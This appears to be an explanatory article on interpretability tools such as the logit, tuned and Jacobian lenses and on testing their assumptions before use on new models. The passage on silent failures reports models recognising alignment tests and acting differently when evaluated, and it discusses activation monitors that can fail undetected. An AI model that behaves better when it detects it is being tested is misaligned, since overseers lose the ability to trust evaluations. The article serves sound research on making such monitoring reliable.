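# Checking an interpretability tool's assumptions before using it on a new model

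## What does an interpretability tool assume about the model it reads?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Training sets the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and no engineer writes down what any of them mean. Researchers have therefore built tools that read or edit the network's internal activity and turn the result into something a person can use, such as a list of words, a label or a score.

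Each of these tools relies on assumptions about the network's design and what training did to it. Researchers usually develop a tool on one or a few models. Others then apply it to models with a different design or training run, where the assumptions may be false. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an intervention that steers one model successfully may not transfer to another.

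### One token's path through a transformer

Researchers designed most of these tools for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running vector, and most of the tools assume that structure.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The model starts from a row of numbers stored for that token in a table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and it becomes the starting value $h_0$ of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each layer computes an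 update and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

The update $F_l$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, which is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". (Strictly, then, $F_l$ also depends on the streams at those earlier positions, and the formula leaves them out to stay readable.) A feedforward block, often called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Since the layers only ever add, the vector after the last of $L$ layers is the embedding plus everything the layers wrote:

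$$h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

The model then rescales this vector, a step called the final normalisation. It multiplies the result by the unembedding, a fixed matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability.

The sum makes transformers convenient to study. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so a researcher can split the score for "Paris" into contributions from each attention head and feedforward block. Normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector. For one fixed input, that divisor is a constant and the split still works. Editing the vector changes the divisor, so a split that treats it as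 constant is then only an approximation.

Four more terms recur throughout. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while it processes an input, as opposed to the weights, which training has fixed. A gradient lists how fast one output number changes as each entry of some vector changes by a tiny amount. A Jacobian does the same for an output that is itself a vector, and so forms a table with a row for each output entry and a column for each input entry. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

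$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the tool's readout matches the model's final prediction and grows as they differ more. If the final prediction gives "Paris" 90% and some other token 10%, while the readout gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units.

### The tools

A lens turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to that layer. The tuned lens applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before these steps, which researchers train for each layer to match the final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead begins by applying the layer's average first-order effect on the final layer.

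A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the property.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. One well-known entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

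Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. Every patch requires a run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effect instead by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. For instance, it can be the average activation on honest text minus the average on dishonest text.

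### Three kinds of assumption

These assumptions require different checks. Reading the model's code is enough to check architectural assumptions. Training assumptions are about what the trained weights do, which can differ between models with identical code, so checking them requires measurements on the model itself. Approximations are known to be inexact, so checking them means measuring how large the error is on that model.

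The code shows whether the model has a single residual stream, whether the layers add to it, where the normalisation sits and whether the unembedding is one fixed matrix. Some designs keep several residual streams in parallel, so the update equation above does not hold for them. Many other changes are milder, and Barez and colleagues list several that are already standard. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a compressed form of attention and a mixture of experts, in which only some of the feedforward blocks run for each token. These change the computation inside $F_l$, but its output is still added to the residual stream. A lens that uses only the residual stream therefore needs no adjustment. A patching experiment on individual attention heads does have to account for grouped-query attention, because several heads share the same keys and values, and an edit to one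 key affects all of them.

The tool's vocabulary is just as easy to check, but people forget to do it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the J-lens, notes that the lens assigns one vector to each token, so in its basic form it has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write. Before searching for a particular word, a researcher can check in a minute whether the new model's tokeniser splits it.

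Assumptions about what a model learns in training are harder to check. The logit lens works only if intermediate layers store information in the same coordinates as the last one, and the update equation doesn't guarantee this. Early layers could write information along one set of directions and later layers could translate it into another. The logit lens fails on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open models with an ordinary additive residual stream, so reading their code would not have revealed the problem.

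Probes rest on a stronger assumption than most reports state, which is that the model uses the property the probe detects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a general problem with tools applied after training, which assume that some structure exists and then try to recover it. The paper notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property. For example, a model that judges film reviews might carry the length of each review in its activations and never use it. Steering results need similar care. Barez and colleagues discuss refusal, where researchers found a single direction that pushes a model towards or away from declining a request. The direction's effect is good evidence that it matters to the behaviour, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

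Patching has a similar problem because it works best when a behaviour depends on a single path through the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews cases where the behaviour depends on several paths. In one, called the "hydra effect", researchers remove a component that looked causally important, but the behaviour survives because other components do the same job.

An approximation's error can be small on one model and large on the next. Gradients are the clearest case. Suppose an output follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the activation $x$ equals 6. The output is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts that setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by about 0.015. The true drop is 0.498, more than thirty times as much. Ferrando and colleagues list this effect, known as saturation, among the standard weaknesses of gradient methods. The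 J-lens also relies on gradients, and it averages them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average when all positions count equally.

You can measure an SAE's error by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people had missed how large the error was because papers reported the loss (the model's average prediction error) on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. The estimate is rough and concerns SAEs from 2024, and one reply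 noted that converting loss into compute is tricky. Still, it shows how the choice of scale can hide a large approximation error.

The table lists, for each tool, the assumption most worth checking on a new model and one sign that it has failed. All the tools also make basic assumptions about the model's architecture, most importantly that the activation they read or edit exists and plays the expected role.

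| Tool | Assumption | Kind | Observable sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Intermediate layers use the output's coordinates | Training | Top tokens are unrelated to the prompt or the answer, even on easy prompts |
| Tuned lens | The trained map still fits these weights and this kind of text | Training | KL divergence from the final prediction is far higher than on the original model |
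| J-lens | An average first-order effect describes individual contexts | Approximation | The top tokens change when a different sample of prompts supplies the average |
| Probe | The model uses the property that the probe detects | Training | Erasing the probe's direction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged |
| SAE | A few dictionary entries account for each activation | Training and approximation | Prediction gets sharply worse with the rebuilt activation in place |
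| Activation patching | No other component makes up for the change | Training | Single patches do nothing, while patching several components together has a large effect |
| Gradient estimate of patching | The output responds in a straight line between the two activations | Approximation | Estimates disagree with real patches on a small sample |
| Steering | The vector moves the intended concept and little else | Training | A random vector of equal length changes the behaviour just as much |

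### Crashes, nonsense and silent failures

A false assumption sometimes causes an error, as when an SAE built for vectors of length 4,096 is given vectors of length 5,120. In other cases, the tool runs but returns obvious nonsense. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

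A silent failure is a wrong result that looks normal and raises no error. Interpretability tools can easily produce one because their output has the same form whether or not their assumptions hold. The logit lens ends in a softmax over the vocabulary, so it returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector of the right length, even one made of random numbers. Similarly, a probe assigns a label to any vector, and a patching experiment always produces a number.

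Interpretability tools can give plausible results even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain-imaging study in which a careless statistical analysis found "activity" in a dead fish, recalls an experiment on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The maps could still look plausible after the experimenters had randomised the network's weights. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study how models change during training, cites the same result for SAEs, which yield plausible interpretations on a network that has never been trained. An untrained network still passes along patterns in its input text, and an SAE can pick those up. Plausibility therefore can't show that an SAE entry reflects something the model learned, though this doesn't mean every entry on a trained model is an artefact.

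*LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports a similar problem with two other methods, one based on attention and one that infers semantic properties. Both looked sound under the usual evaluations, and only diagnostic controls revealed that their premises did not hold.

A tool can also fail silently in a subtler way, by giving an accurate readout of something other than what the user wants to know. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules and asked AI agents to predict further decisions from ten labelled examples, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. Their analysis suggests that gradients tracked which input fields drove the decision. The other readouts mostly reflected which fields and values were present in the task. The models did represent those fields, so such a readout would not look false, but it would mislead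 anyone who wanted to know why a model made a decision.

Silent failures matter most because nobody looks for them. They are worst in tools meant to detect problems, since a broken detector and a well-behaved model produce the same reading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team, describes a case where a tool did work. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's alignment tests, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. If the vector had had no effect on that model, the rate would have stayed at 0%, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was aligned.

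Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the team corroborated its findings with independent methods.

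Anthropic has since made monitoring internal activity a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a full account of neural networks to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. These methods can already help find problems that reading the model's output may miss, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Each new release also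 gives the monitor a new set of weights to read, and if the monitor stops working without producing an error, it will keep reporting that there are no problems.

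## Do the middle layers use the output's coordinates?

The logit lens needs no training and only a few lines of code, so it is a natural first tool to try on a new model. In some models most layers, including the middle ones, share the output's coordinates, while in others only the last few do.

### What the lens leaves out

The final state is the state at layer $\ell$ plus every later update:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

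The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation and measures how often the shortcut fails. The derivation suits models that normalise the input to each block but not the residual stream itself. It doesn't suit post-norm models, because they normalise the stream.

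Dropping the sum is harmless under two assumptions. The first is that the basis is stable, meaning that a given direction represents the same thing at layer $\ell$ as at the final layer. The second is that the later updates average to zero across many prompts, though they may change the prediction a great deal on any one prompt.

A toy model shows what happens when the basis changes. Its residual stream has two numbers, its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and it has no normalisation. The first number is A's logit and the second is B's, so a final state of (3, 1) gives A a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, which is about 0.88.

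Now suppose a middle layer already holds the same content but turned by 90 degrees, so that it stores $(x, y)$ as $(-y, x)$. Its state is (−1, 3). No information has gone missing, and a later layer only has to turn the vector back. The lens, however, takes −1 as A's logit and 3 as B's, and reports B with probability 0.98. That is the wrong token, at higher confidence than the model has in the right one. Applying the reverse rotation before the lens repairs the readout:

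$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averaging assumption can fail even without any rotation. Suppose the later layers add (4, 0) on every prompt. If the final output is (3, 1), the middle layer holds (−1, 1), and the lens gives B a probability of 0.88. Adding (4, 0) before applying the lens makes A the top answer again.

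Something like the rotation happens in real networks. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes the middle layers of a specially built transformer as using a rotated frame. Decoding those layers directly gave illegible results, but a trained correction for each layer made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-Neo

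The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2. Readouts from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes crude guesses at the right kind of word. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". By the middle of the network, the model's final output token usually ranked near the top of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the remaining layers refined the order.

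In the same post, nostalgebraist noted that the lens might not have worked on GPT-2 because of the rotation problem. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, yet be unreadable through the lens. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so the model doesn't have to learn to leave information where it is. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make a shared basis likely but don't guarantee it. When nostalgebraist tried the lens in 2021 on GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, it extracted little useful information.

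A modified lens, which runs the intermediate state through the model's last layer before unembedding it, helped on some models but was only a partial fix on GPT-Neo. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B an excerpt from a well-known machine learning abstract, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. They found that it also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta.

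GPT-2 itself still passes this check. A hobbyist's 2026 post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, tested the small version on 60 held-out prompts and found that the model's final choice of token had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. Much early teaching material and code uses GPT-2, so people can easily base their expectations of the lens on an unusually favourable model.

### Measuring the mismatch

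The most direct check is to apply the lens at every layer to a sample of ordinary text and measure the perplexity of its next-token predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, and a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If the model suits the lens, perplexity falls fairly steadily across the layers to the model's own perplexity. If it stays high and then drops at the last layer or two, that suggests the earlier layers use different coordinates, but doesn't prove it, because perplexity can also be high at layers where the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

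The last point on the curve tests the code. At the final layer, the lens is the model's own output step, so its predictions should match the model's exactly. If they don't, the code is probably missing a normalisation or taking an activation from the wrong place.

The hobbyist's post shows that the rank of the correct token, though easier to read than perplexity, can be misleading. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias to its token scores at the output, and that bias correlates with how common each token is (0.656), so common tokens rank well even when the layer contributes nothing. With the bias removed, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer tested worsened from 43 to 910. In another experiment, a heavily pruned lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ever came top across all 60 prompts, and all were generic filler such as commas and spaces. Counting the distinct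 top tokens would catch this and takes one line of code.

A second problem is bias towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text and did the same for the model's final output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would agree even if individual predictions differed. The KL divergence between the averages was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which means the lens gave typical tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability on (geometric) average. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two open models of very different sizes, was 0.0068 bits, or a difference in probability of about half a percent.

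The bias also undermines a common way of describing the lens, as showing a model changing its mind from layer to layer. A rational forecaster's opinions shouldn't move in a predictable direction. But if the lens always underrates "the" at layer 10, anyone who knows this can predict that "the" will gain probability later, whatever the prompt. The paper argues that someone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the lens and expect to win indefinitely. The check involves computing both averages on the new model and looking at the tokens with the largest ratios, as well as at the single divergence figure.

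The third measurement is input echo. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, rather than a plausible continuation. The echo may well be an accurate readout, since the stream starts as the input token's embedding and a layer can keep that information. It becomes an error when someone reads it as a prediction. On GPT-2, by contrast, Nostalgebraist was struck that the early layers almost never looked like the input, although the input token often kept a fairly high rank. So the same lens gives information about the input on one model and about the output on another, without indicating which. The check is to count how often the top token at each layer equals the current input token, and to compare that with how often the model's final prediction does.

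The fourth measurement needs no readout at all. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across a sample of text, which describes the shape of the cloud of activations at a layer. For two layers with covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, Belrose and colleagues used

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle C_1, C_2\rangle_F}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the denominator removes differences in overall size. In Pythia 12B, similarity fell as the number of layers between two states grew. The paper calls this representational drift. The covariance at the final layer also often changed sharply, which is bad news for a lens that treats every layer as if it were the final one.

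Outlier dimensions can hide this drift. Layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two coordinates so large that they dominate the covariance, and the smooth drift appears only when they are removed. Outliers can also distort a readout through the normalisation. If a vector has 4,095 numbers of size 1 and one of size 1,000, dividing by the root-mean-square shrinks every number by a factor of about 16, which leaves the outlier at about 64. The ordinary coordinates then barely affect the logits, while the outlier gives a large, nearly constant bonus to the same few tokens on every prompt. If the model's last layers normally shrink that coordinate, the problem never appears in the model's own output. Covariance similarity is therefore worth computing both with and without the largest coordinates.

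Covariance similarity predicts how well a correction trained for one layer works on another. When Belrose and colleagues transferred corrections this way, the increase in error had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the two layers. But high similarity doesn't show that two layers use the same coordinates. Covariance stays the same if you add a constant to every activation, or if you replace every activation $h$ with $-h$, which reverses the lens's ranking. Low similarity to the final layer is therefore a warning, but a layer with high similarity still needs the other three checks.

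### Training a correction for each layer

The tuned lens repairs both assumptions by learning the repair from data:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or any other linear change of coordinates, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for whatever the later layers add on average. In the toy model they would be the reverse rotation and the constant (4, 0). Training picks the pair that brings the readout closest to the model's final distribution $p$, averaged over ordinary text:

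$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

Belrose and colleagues initialize $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, so training starts from the plain logit lens, and train for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs, and a set trained on a base model often still works after that model is fine-tuned. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens on every model family they tried, and much less bias. On the same GPT-Neo prompt where the logit lens failed until layer 21, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions from earlier layers.

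Comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens helps to interpret a bad perplexity curve. If the logit lens does badly at a layer and the tuned lens does well, the layer may hold the information in coordinates other than the output's. If both do badly, the layer either hasn't computed the answer or stores it in a form that no affine map can decode.

The tuned lens's training target has to make sense for the input, though. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens and the logit lens on visual tokens, the positions where a language model receives pieces of an image. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points on one pairing of language model and image encoder and lowered it on the other three. In layers 24 to 31 of OLMo with CLIP, it was 31 to 44 points behind. This is probably because a model's next-token prediction in the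 middle of an image means very little, so the lens learns nothing useful by matching it. Results on text shouldn't be applied to images without a separate test.

### Does the trained map read the layer or guess the answer?

The map is trained against the model's own output rather than the true next token so that it gets no reward for adding information the model lacks. But the map can still learn to supply results that the later layers compute and layer $\ell$ has not yet computed. Suppose an early layer encodes only that the question is about the colour of a planet. A map trained on enough text could output "red" because red is the usual answer, and the readout would look as if the model had already computed the answer.

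*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, and "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. On larger sets of prompts where the researchers knew which intermediate concept the model needed, the tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens did. It recovered almost none on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

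In the same paper, Anthropic's researchers tested which part of each map gave the tuned lens its advantage. In roughly the first third of the network, the matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect. Removing the constant $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readout nearly identical to the logit lens's, so almost all of the improvement came from a vector that is the same for every input. The researchers chose tests that suit their own Jacobian lens, which becomes the logit lens if its gradient matrix is replaced with the identity. That choice doesn't affect the result about the constant, which anyone with a trained lens can repeat.

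In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final output. They concluded that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it, since common tokens are the best bet when little context is available. But if a layer gives the lens's trained map no useful information, the map's best output is the average next-token distribution, so common tokens will come top whether or not the model has guessed anything.

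Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens in support of their view, and their evidence is stronger for the middle layers. In those layers, the lens suggested that the model first gathers the possible answers to a multiple-choice question and then chooses among them. They tested this by moving activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice one. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, and that depth closely matched the one the lens had suggested. This result supports the middle-layer readouts with a method that doesn't use the lens, but it provides little evidence about the guesses at the first layer.

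In their own causal test, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, replaced each with its average value, and measured the effect on the model. Directions that mattered to the lens also tended to matter to the model (rank correlation 0.89). This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on features irrelevant to the model. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a cue such as "this is about a planet's colour" would matter to both the lens and the later layers.

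Cases where the readout disagrees with the final output are better evidence, since a map that only anticipated the output should agree with it. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. The accuracy of the tuned lens readout peaked in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the lens was reading something that the output no longer showed.

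*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a cleaner case. The language models read sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-token probabilities a researcher can calculate. Tuned-lens readouts from intermediate layers came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did, even though the lens was trained only to match that output. The paper concludes that a near-optimal prediction exists in the early-to-middle layers and that later computation pulls the output slightly away from it. The lens is also a simple map, so it might smooth out some errors in the output it imitates, which could explain part of the gap.

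These results suggest that a tuned lens reads real information from middle layers, mixed with an unknown amount of anticipation. It is a reasonable tool for finding the depth at which a model's output becomes predictable, but a poor one for finding the intermediate steps that led to it, because the likely answer pushes them off the list. Two tests help to show how far these limits apply to a new model. The first is to train a version of the lens with only the constant $b_\ell$ and see how much of the improvement remains. The second is to try prompts with a known intermediate step, like the one about Mars, and see whether that step ever appears.

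The plain logit lens has this problem too. Barez and colleagues point out that it is correlational, so a token in the readout may not be one that the model uses. The choice between the two lenses also changes the results. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) looked for cases where a model answered wrongly but a lens could still find the right answer inside it. Of the cases that either the logit lens or a tuned reader flagged, both flagged only 36% to 59%, depending on the model. The paper therefore reports every result separately for each reader.

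### Which current models pass?

None of the recent models tested clearly passes at every layer. On text, the logit lens usually fails in early layers and works in later ones, and the layer where it starts to work varies by model.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on twelve simple tasks, such as naming antonyms and capital cities. Correct answers became readable with the lens only at around layers 28 to 32, and Llama and Mistral have just 32 layers. Steering vectors for the same tasks worked best when added at layers 2 to 8. On some tasks, they steered the model even though the lens couldn't find the correct answer at any layer.

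Nadaf argues that mismatched coordinates don't explain this, because a trained correction closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. But the correction was diagonal, so it could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them. It couldn't have undone the 90-degree rotation in the toy model, where A's logit sits in the second coordinate. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network, recovered the answer in 5 of 10 cases, so the information was present in at least those five, even though the lens would not have shown it.

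The pattern is similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the logit lens is useful across a wider range of layers. In its comparison, Anthropic found that the lens begins to surface intermediate concepts at about layer 62 and called it "a very useful tool" in the layers where it works.

The evidence for Qwen3.6 is less settled. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) compares layers using a lens-based score that it calls loudness. The logit-lens score has a clear peak at layer 13 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but it is flat from layer 0 to layer 33 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Layer 2 has the highest value on Qwen, but the paper notes that this carries no information about depth. A script that picked the highest-scoring layer would have returned layer 2 without a warning. Jacobian-lens scores varied widely on the same model, so the flatness comes from the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace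 Paper* reports replicating the Anthropic paper's core claims on a related model, Qwen 3.6 27B. It lists among that paper's claims that the logit lens also works, though less well than the Jacobian lens.

A model's configuration file shows whether its weights are tied, meaning that one matrix both embeds input tokens and scores output tokens. Tying gives input and output the same coordinates, but Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the lens did worse in the early layers of a tied model. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model, using tuned lenses trained for the same number of steps. At the input layer, the lens's predictions diverged from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. They think the shared matrix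 is shaped mainly by output scoring early in training, which leaves the first layers with embeddings less suited to representing input. The two versions also had somewhat different training data, so tying may not account for the whole difference.

Knowing that a model ties its weights isn't enough to predict whether it passes. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B both tie their weights, but the lens works only on GPT-2. Tying is still a reason to test each size of a model separately, because it can vary by size. The Qwen3 models up to 4B tie their weights and those from 8B upward don't, so a result for Qwen3-8B may not hold for Qwen3-4B. Gemma also ties its weights, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 and 3 don't.

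*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between models, in a study of eight open models that take video, audio and text. The table shows how often each model correctly answered ordinary questions about a video, and the highest probability the logit lens assigned to the correct answer at any layer.

| Model | Correct answers | Peak logit-lens probability |
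|---|---|---|
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8% | 0.732 |
| OLA | 71.0% | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 0.685 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 0.255 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 0.035 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 0.005 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 0.002 |

The two columns roughly agree for the first four models, but OmniVinci has the highest accuracy and a lens probability of almost zero. Mismatched coordinates in the middle layers can't easily explain this if the peak includes the final layer. The final layer's readout is the model's own output, so a model that answers 75% of questions correctly should score far above 0.005. A measurement error seems more likely, such as looking for the token "D" when the model writes " D" with a space, or reading a position where the model writes something else before its answer. Checking that the last layer reproduces the model's output,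 and that its top token is the one being scored, would separate these explanations in a few minutes.

If the lens passes in only some layers, it can still be used in those layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. It also treats the results as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence. Anyone using the lens on a new model can do the same, choosing the range of layers based on measurements of that model.

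## Does a lens built from the model's own gradients solve the problem?

The tuned lens learns its correction by imitating the model's output, which also teaches it to guess. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead takes its correction from the model's gradients, which show how a small change to a middle layer would alter the final one. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

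### From a gradient to a readout

Pick a position $t$ in a prompt and change the residual stream there, at layer $\ell$, by a tiny vector $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries part of it to later positions. At position $t'$, the final residual stream shifts by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian. It varies with the prompt and the position because the model isn't linear. A Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes the effect a direction usually has with the particular use the model makes of it there. The J-lens averages many Jacobians to keep the usual effect:

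$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers the starting positions, the same and all later target positions, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The readout then works like the logit lens with one extra multiplication:

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

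The top tokens are the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why "later" matters in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up what it knows about Jordan as soon as it reads the name. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word at that point, but it becomes likely a few words later.

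Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for every entry of the residual stream. With 5,120 entries, 1,000 prompts need about five million passes and ten prompts need 51,200. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the other two lenses. A replication that follows the formula exactly may not match the Sonnet lens, because the formula runs to the final layer and the Sonnet lens stops one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout.

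In the toy model from the previous section, the J-lens corrects the logit lens's errors from changed coordinates but not those from later updates with a non-zero average. When the middle layer stores its content turned by 90 degrees, the later layer's Jacobian is the reverse rotation on every prompt, so the J-lens gives the right answer. When the later layers instead add (4, 0) to every state, the J-lens fails. A constant has no derivative, so the Jacobian is the identity and the J-lens gives B a probability of 0.88, the same as the logit lens. Having no constant is also an advantage, because the constant was the part of the tuned lens that ignored the input in early layers.

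### Where an average first-order effect can mislead

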